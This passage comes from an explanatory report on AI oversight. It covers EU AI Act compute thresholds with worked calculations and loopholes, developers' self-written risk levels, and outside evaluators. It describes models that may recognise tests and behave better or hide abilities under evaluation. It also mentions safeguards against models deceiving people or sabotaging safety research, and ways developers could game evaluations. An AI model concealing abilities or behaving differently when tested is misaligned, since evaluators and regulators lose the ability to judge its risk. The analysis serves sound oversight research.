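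The notification gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains the method. Neither fund managers nor providers of hiring tools have to send an authority a comparable calculation. But a provider that estimates that its model is below the threshold has nothing to report, like one that classifies its system as outside Annex III.

### A worked estimate

Developers commonly estimate training computation as

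*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*,

where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens, the words or parts of words in the training data. Of the six operations, about two process the token and four work out how to adjust the parameter. Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and for these *P* is the number of active ones.

Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations, which is 10% below the threshold of 10²⁵.

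The provider can check this against its hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, each chip's top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Suppose it has 10,000 chips that can each do 989 trillion operations a second and run at half that speed. They would perform 9 × 10²⁴ operations in about 21 days and reach the threshold a little over two days later.

Under the guidelines, providers should generally add to the main run all other computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, including later training and the generation of private synthetic data (training text written by an AI model). Suppose a model of the same size generates 5 trillion tokens of this text. Generation takes only the first two operations per parameter, so this adds 2 × 10¹¹ × 5 × 10¹² = 10²⁴. Later training on about 0.8 trillion tokens adds roughly another 5 × 10²³. This brings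 the total to 1.05 × 10²⁵, so the provider has to notify.

| What the provider counts | Total operations | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Main run only | 9.0 × 10²⁴ | Below, but the count is incomplete |
| Main run, all synthetic data and later training | 1.05 × 10²⁵ | Above |
| The same, with only the tenth of the synthetic data it kept | 9.6 × 10²⁴ | Below, but the count is wrong |
| The same, after publishing all the synthetic data | 9.5 × 10²⁴ | Below, and apparently allowed |

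The third count is wrong because it omits discarded samples, which the guidelines include. The fourth relies on an exception for publicly accessible synthetic data, which the Commission made because such data may be impossible to tell apart from other public text. Read literally, the exception lets this provider drop below the threshold by putting its synthetic data online.

Providers can also leave out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of the "parent" model in distillation, where a smaller model learns from a larger one. The last exception could matter most, because a company might use 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train a large model and then pass on much of its ability to a small one that stays under the threshold. The company has to declare the large model if it is also on the EU market, but the small one could still fall outside the class.

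### Tolerances and modified models

The Commission accepts estimates that the provider believes to be accurate within 30%. If a provider reports 9 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the true figure could therefore be anywhere from 6.3 × 10²⁴ to 1.17 × 10²⁵. Any provider that reports more than about 7.7 × 10²⁴ could be above the 10²⁵ threshold without knowing it.

The formula can lead to a larger mistake. The Commission gives it for "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token, and defines *P* as the total number of parameters. If the model in the example has a trillion parameters in total, putting that figure into the formula gives 9 × 10²⁵, which is ten times too high. The guidelines' more general method counts the operations the model actually performs, which supports using the active parameters.

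In the European Commission's view, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training computation. For the model at 1.05 × 10²⁵, that means training it on almost six trillion more tokens. A company that cannot know or estimate the original total uses a third of the legal threshold instead. The Commission's *General FAQ* defends this high bar as a way to let most developers build on existing models without heavy duties. But a company could train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests with far less computation.

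The one-third rule also appears to let two companies pass the threshold together without either having to notify. Suppose one company stops at 9 × 10²⁴ and sells the model, and an unrelated company adds the remaining 1.5 × 10²⁴. The total is the same as before, but the second company has added only a sixth of the original computation, so it does not become a provider. The Commission could still object, because it describes the rule as indicative.

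### Arguing a model out of the class

With its notification, a provider can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The burden of proof is on the provider, which should submit evidence such as actual or forecast benchmark results. It cannot rely on safeguards such as a filter for dangerous requests, because the Commission treats these as ways of managing the risk and not as grounds for removing the model from the systemic-risk class.

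The duties continue while the Commission decides, which gives a provider with a doubtful case a reason to supply good evidence quickly. If the Commission accepts the provider's argument, the duties end when it informs the provider, who must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. Under the Article 6(3) exemption, by contrast, the provider's own conclusion stands until an authority objects.

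The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. It can do this when a provider has failed to notify it, in which case the duties apply from the date the model qualified and the provider risks a fine. It can also designate a model below the threshold whose capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. The criteria include the model's size, its benchmark results and how many people and businesses use it. The provider of such a model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

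### Powers in force and the missing public record

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could only designate models and rule on providers' arguments. It could not impose fines. According to the Commission, the AI Office spent that year receiving information and discussing compliance with providers, most of which had signed the EU's code of practice.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models and require corrective measures. In serious cases it can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The maximum fine is the same as for a large provider of high-risk systems. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

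The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). This was less than 13 months after the duties began, a slightly shorter interval than the one before Denmark's review of Article 9 funds. The AI Office also opened a channel for whistleblowers, which could help when the evidence is in a company's own training records. In September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman publicly raised the possibility of recalls (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) notes that critics still complain about the pace of enforcement and the resources behind it.

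Outsiders can see very little of this process. The Act requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, subject to trade secrets, but it does not require anyone to publish the notifications or the providers' arguments. As of early December 2026, no notification, rebuttal or designation seems to be public, and no official list is easy to find. Cornelißen reports that the Commission would not even disclose which model versions are available in the EU. Where a developer publishes its parameter and token counts, anyone can multiply them to estimate the training compute, but not the compute used for later training or synthetic data. For other models, outsiders have the same problem as the Cornell students in New York: they cannot tell whether a model is lawfully absent or undeclared.

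### What a number fixes

The supervisors' hypothetical bond fund scored 0% or 75% under the same definition, depending on how its manager counted. Two honest engineers' estimates of the same training run should be much closer than that. Any remaining disputes are limited to models near the threshold, because a 30% tolerance doesn't help a company whose model took 10²⁶ operations. An inspector with the company's chip records can settle most of these disputes.

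The computing threshold does not define the duties that follow from crossing it. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, complains that providers still partly define what "frontier" and "safe" mean, and that they decide when they have tested enough without having to disclose that this is a decision. Two providers can therefore agree that their models are in the class and still do very different amounts of work.

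### Better algorithms and longer thinking

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Suppose, for illustration, that the amount needed halves every year. After three years, a model trained with 1.25 × 10²⁴ operations would match one that once took 10²⁵, but its provider would not have to report it because it would fall below the threshold.

Legislators expected this, so the Act requires the Commission to change the threshold when algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware make it necessary. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows that the July 2026 amendment left the threshold at 10²⁵. The Commission was already looking at alternatives by then. MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025) lists six reports from the Commission's research arm, on subjects including computing thresholds, safety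 benchmarks and a model's reach.

The threshold also becomes too broad over time, because as companies buy more chips, more models cross it while the best ones move further ahead. The Commission does not treat "most advanced" as a fixed level of ability, so if a model crosses the threshold in 2028 but only matches the leaders of 2025, its developer might get it out of the class by arguing that better models exist. Yet it would be no less useful to an attacker than the 2025 models were. Classification depends on how a model compares with the leading ones, and only indirectly on how much harm it could do. Changing the threshold would not solve this, because a higher one would miss more of the efficient models and a lower one would include more of the ordinary ones.

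The legal total also leaves out computation done while a model is in use, since it covers only work done before deployment. Many current models reason at length before they answer. If the model in the example writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning instead of 1,000, it uses about 2 × 10¹⁶ operations on one answer instead of 2 × 10¹⁴. It may solve much harder problems that way, but its training total stays the same. If the provider had kept that reasoning private and trained the model on it before release, the same operations would have counted.

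These objections are good in principle, but there is little public evidence that the threshold has missed a dangerous model. The incidents that led to the recall warning involved agents from OpenAI, one of the largest developers, whose leading models are almost certainly above the threshold. The Commission does not seem to have announced the designation of any smaller model.

The threshold is best defended as just a way to decide which models the AI Office should look at first. It can be used before a model exists and can be benchmarked. Mistakes caused by setting the threshold too low are easier to correct than those caused by setting it too high, because a provider wrongly included has every reason to contest it, while the AI Office would have to notice a missed model that nobody reported. That is a reason to keep the threshold fairly low and accept some unnecessary notifications.

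## Risk levels that AI developers write and apply themselves

The EU set the computing threshold, and providers only have to count the computing they use. But in their own safety policies, AI developers decide which abilities would make a model dangerous, test for those abilities, declare whether a model has them and choose what happens next. They can also change the definition of a risk level after a model has come close to it.

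The policies began as voluntary promises. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published one in September 2023, and in May 2024 Google DeepMind became the third of the leading developers to do so. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI, these policies have since served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU.

### What the levels measure

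OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated April 2025 and apparently still in force, covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up its own improvement. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one with "Critical" capability could create new ones. OpenAI promises not to release a High model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A Critical model requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI plans no release.

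Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could pose severe risks unless the company adds protections.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has four thresholds. One covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and another covers models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new ones. A third covers models that an organisation relies on so heavily that sabotage by them could make a later catastrophe much more likely. The last covers automated research, especially research on AI.

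Most of these definitions depend on words such as "significantly", so two careful developers could test the same model and disagree. Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet specify in advance which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold.

### Who decides, and what follows

At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but management makes the final decision, The Decoder reports. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. They need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, only when their case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose much of the risk anyway. Google DeepMind added a governance section to its safety framework in April 2026. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, calls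 the section thin and criticises the company's continued reliance on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

| Developer | Levels | Who decides | What a high level triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Four capability thresholds | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The company's own planned safeguards, plus recommendations that it does not promise to follow alone |
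| OpenAI | High and Critical, in three areas | Management, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice | Safeguards before release (High) or during development (Critical) |
| Google DeepMind | Critical levels, and since April 2026 tracked levels | The company's internal governance | Security and deployment protections |

Anthropic recommends much stricter safeguards for the industry than it plans to adopt on its own. If AI starts to automate AI research, the company plans to log all critical development work, search the logs for security threats, test its models' alignment systematically, and publish the findings with outside review. For the industry, it recommends that a developer make a strong argument that neither a hostile state nor the developer's own chief executive could use the models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them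 unilaterally".

### Levels that moved

A fund manager who disliked an SFDR class could only move the fund. An AI developer can also move the class.

Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The February 2026 rewrite replaced that promise with the split between plans and recommendations. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. The argument is serious, but the new policy requires little of Anthropic when a model crosses a threshold. It still commits the company to delay in one situation, when it has or will soon have a model past the automated-research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind.

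The same rewrite removed a lower threshold for AI research, which had been in the policy since March 2025 and covered models that could fully automate entry-level research work. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, according to its public change log, but admitted that ruling it out took assessments "more subjective than we would like". The remaining threshold covers AI that could replace the company's entire research staff or that doubles the pace of AI progress. Anthropic kept some of the scrutiny by committing to publish reports on sabotage risk for its more capable models.

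In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that "doubling" referred to the pace of AI progress, not to researchers' productivity. It said this did not significantly change the substance, but the reading it chose is harder to meet, since researchers who get twice as much done do not necessarily make progress twice as fast. Later that month, it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

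Changes at the other two companies have also been mixed. OpenAI cut its scheme to two levels in 2025 and moved persuasion from the framework to other policies. Google DeepMind (2025) sharpened the definitions of its critical levels to identify the threats that need the strictest measures. This makes the levels clearer but can also mean that fewer models reach them. The analysis of Google DeepMind's April 2026 update describes the new tracked levels and a stronger security standard as improvements.

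### How the policies became legal duties

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework that includes their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The state sets none of these thresholds. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

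New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, follows much the same model and is due to apply from 1 January 2027. Developers will have to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, while California generally allows 15 days.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but signing it is the simplest way for a provider to show that it complies with the AI Act. Providers of models with systemic risk who sign its safety chapter write their own "systemic risk tiers". They must define the tiers by measurable capabilities and include at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must therefore assess harmful manipulation even if they leave persuasion out of their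 own frameworks, as OpenAI has done.

| Rule | What the developer must do with its own levels | Applies from | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Define tiers, assess each model against them and send the results to the AI Office | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| SB 53 | Publish a framework, follow it and make no misleading statements about compliance | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
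| RAISE Act | Publish and follow a framework | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The American laws mainly punish broken promises, as Luxembourg's regulator did in the Aviva case, and so favour developers that promise little. They also may not cover a company's best-known policy. Anthropic handles SB 53 in a separate compliance framework, so California can't necessarily enforce the commitments in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

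The American penalties are small for the largest developers. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than an hour, and its maximum fine in the EU would be about 300 times that amount. The AI Office also receives the company's reasoning and can question whether the tiers make sense, whereas an enforcer in California mostly has to show that a company didn't follow what it wrote.

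### Claude Opus 4 and safeguards before proof

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, it applied the stronger of its two sets of safeguards then in use, called ASL-3. These included filters that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and tighter security against theft of the model. Anthropic had ruled out that its earlier models had reached the capability threshold that required these safeguards. It concluded that it could not rule this out for Claude Opus 4, though it had not established that the model had reached the threshold.

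Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* as it stood in May 2025, the company could use the lower standard only if a model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, so uncertainty favoured the higher standard. Under the AI Act's Article 6(3) exemption, uncertainty favours the lower class.

Anthropic had also made ASL-3 easier to meet eight days before the release. It amended a footnote so that the security standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. The company called this a minor revision, and most of the safeguards did not change. Still, the ASL-3 label referred to a weaker standard in late May than it had at the start of the month.

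A declared level also does not show that the safeguards are working everywhere. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed in its own risk report that its bioweapon filters had been off for some contractor traffic for 11 months. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also downgraded its February verdict on the risk. The company's policy requires it to report noteworthy departures from the safeguards it has described, and in this case the requirement did lead to disclosure, though late.

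### GPT-5.3-Codex and the words "in conjunction with"

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the model "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026). In the model's safety report, however, OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold and was treating it as High as a precaution.

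Within days the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. These safeguards protect against misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group read the framework as requiring them for any model rated High in cybersecurity. OpenAI replied that they were necessary only when high cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently over long periods), and that the model had not shown such autonomy. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the company conceded the framework was "ambiguous" and had tried to clarify it in the model's safety report.

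The ambiguity was already apparent in April 2025. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outsider's summary of the new framework from that month, listed safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use among the consequences of High cyber capability, but qualified this with "probably". This supports OpenAI's claim to have acted in good faith, but it also means that the company had about ten months to fix the text before the question mattered. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode thinks there was nothing to fix, because he did not find the documents ambiguous.

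OpenAI's defence is weakest on autonomy. In 2025 the company listed long-range autonomy among the abilities it was still developing evaluations for. In 2026 it still had no definitive test, so it relied on proxy tests and the judgement of its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. Its case for not needing the safeguards therefore depended on the absence of an ability it could not measure directly. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led public benchmarks for autonomous work. That doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex was autonomous enough to need the safeguards, but it makes it harder to accept a confident claim that it was not.

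California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no official finding seems to have followed, so the allegation remains unproven. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the possible violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little of companies beyond following a plan they chose themselves.

OpenAI chose the higher risk class for the release when the evidence was uncertain, but then read that class's duties narrowly and allegedly fell short of them. An observer who recorded only the rating would have concluded that the company had erred on the side of safety.

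### How close to double is double

Anthropic's research threshold includes a doubling of the rate of progress, meaning that one year brings as much progress as two years would at the normal rate. In the policy's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, so the effective scale of AI training grows 9-fold. At double the rate, it grows 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year.

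In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to the private version and calculated that its figures implied a factor of 1.97. In the policy's example, a factor of 1.97 would mean about 76-fold growth (9^1.97), compared with 81-fold for a factor of 2 (9^2). Both statements are true, but the difference between 76-fold and 81-fold is a weak basis for deciding whether a company has passed a safety threshold, especially when researchers also have to estimate what the normal rate would have been and how much of the acceleration AI caused.

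In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that they had not. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded from its public report that Anthropic had already passed the threshold (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). AP (2026) reported the finding as AI development at Anthropic running about twice as fast as a year earlier, whereas the policy's baseline is the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much to the research.

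On 2 November 2026, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, it published a safety report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it judged, with uncertainty, that the model did not meet the threshold. The next day, it told prospective shareholders that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The policy allows this because the threshold applies if the company observes "or expects" a doubling. If the company waited for measured results, it would declare the level only after the research that produced it.

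But a declaration based on forecasts is hard for outsiders to check, and the filing did not specify which future models Anthropic meant. The policy requires a full outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, one that the company concludes has crossed the research threshold. Anthropic has now declared that its rate of progress meets the threshold, but it has not named a model that does. It could therefore argue that the review is not yet required, although METR has been reviewing its reports anyway.

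### Why a developer might claim a high level

Developers have more mixed incentives than providers under the EU's high-risk rules. A high risk level can require extra safeguards, slow releases and annoy customers whose harmless questions trigger a filter. It also suggests that the model is powerful and its maker responsible, which a company may want the public to believe.

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. He also writes that many recruits joined because of a particular responsible practice, and that customers and the media sometimes respond similarly. He calls these effects "very strong". He has an interest in that conclusion, but such effects would explain why companies publicise ratings they could have kept private.

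OpenAI did so again in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached that conclusion only the night before. The announcement was probably useful both as an early warning to people who defend computer networks and as a preview of a very capable product.

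The share filing also gives the company's lawyers a reason to disclose a threshold early, because a company selling shares can be sued for hiding a serious risk. Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic* (2026), citing TechCrunch, notes that a prospectus is also a sales document. For investors, news that AI is doubling the pace of a company's research is partly a warning and partly a reason to buy.

Which motive is stronger depends largely on how much of a burden the level imposes, as it did for fund managers. When Anthropic's policy still included a promise to pause, declaring a high level could have stopped development. Under the current policy, it leads mainly to security projects, monitoring and reports, many of which the company had planned anyway. Developers will therefore probably declare high levels more readily than before, and resist most strongly when a declaration would delay a release.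 OpenAI's response in the GPT-5.3-Codex case fits this pattern, since it accepted the rating but not the additional safeguards.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders cannot check from a company's website how it applies its own risk levels. In October 2026, Anthropic therefore gave a team from METR access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that much of the evidence is too sensitive to publish, so evaluators should see it and report their conclusions. Evaluators may not hold shares in the company. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

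Two METR reviews illustrate what the new arrangement changed. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October, under the older terms. They saw only the internal risk report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact anything, though it did neither. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, drew on far more internal data. Anthropic could no longer block publication but could still redact non-public information. According to the assessment, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative.

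Anthropic's stated reason was that the material could help other developers move faster. This is plausible, and it is a safety argument as well as a commercial one. But readers must now trust METR instead of Anthropic. This is an improvement, because METR has less to gain from a flattering result and has published unwelcome ones. For example, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's February 2026 claim that the risk from automated research was very low.

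In mid-November OpenAI announced similar agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. METR now works inside two rival companies, which could help it compare how strictly each applies its levels. It also means that a small nonprofit does much of the outside checking.

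The evaluators are less independent than a public inspector. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) discusses the questions this raises. The companies choose which evaluators to admit and what to show them, and could choose others next year. Evaluators can publish a disagreement, but they cannot change a model's level, order a safeguard or impose a fine. If METR thinks a developer has declared too low a level, the developer can release the model anyway.

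### Models that recognise a test

Even an evaluator with full access has to infer a model's abilities from its behaviour. A model that can tell it is being tested may behave differently than in ordinary use. A weak result could then mean that the model lacks the ability or that it did not show it, and a model that behaves well could be doing so only because it is being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

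A low risk level is harder to establish than a high one when a model may recognise that it is being tested. A model that succeeds at a dangerous task has the ability, whatever it knew about the test. If it fails, it may still have the ability, so evaluators need further evidence, such as its performance in real work, its internal activity or the results of training designed to draw the ability out. A policy that lets a developer choose the lower level whenever its tests find no dangerous ability will become less reliable as models get better at recognising tests.

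### Perplexity as a common yardstick

On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Shared limits would address Anthropic's complaint that one company cannot hold back alone. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure.

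Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, at each step, gives a probability to every possible next token. If it gives the correct tokens probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = (1/*p*₁ × 1/*p*₂ × … × 1/*p*ₙ)^(1/*n*).

Suppose the model gives three correct tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Its perplexity is (2 × 4 × 8)^(1/3) = 4, the same as if it had chosen among four equally likely tokens each time. A better model has a lower perplexity.

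The measure is numerical, developers already calculate it, and it reflects what a model has learned more closely than a count of training operations does. Unlike the EU's threshold, it also reflects gains from better algorithms. Comparisons would still need common rules, because companies divide text into tokens differently and can choose easier or harder passages.

On 4 December, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that limiting perplexity would push developers towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from how well it completes tasks.

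A developer could cheat by altering the tested version so that every correct token received half its former probability. The perplexity in the example would rise from 4 to 8, making the model look weaker, and the developer could undo the change for customers. Reinforcement learning creates a harder problem because it involves no deception. It can make a model much better at writing software or planning an attack without making it better at predicting ordinary text. An outside body could prevent the cruder kinds of cheating by keeping the test passages secret and measuring the model that customers use, but it would still need other tests to detect abilities gained through reinforcement learning.
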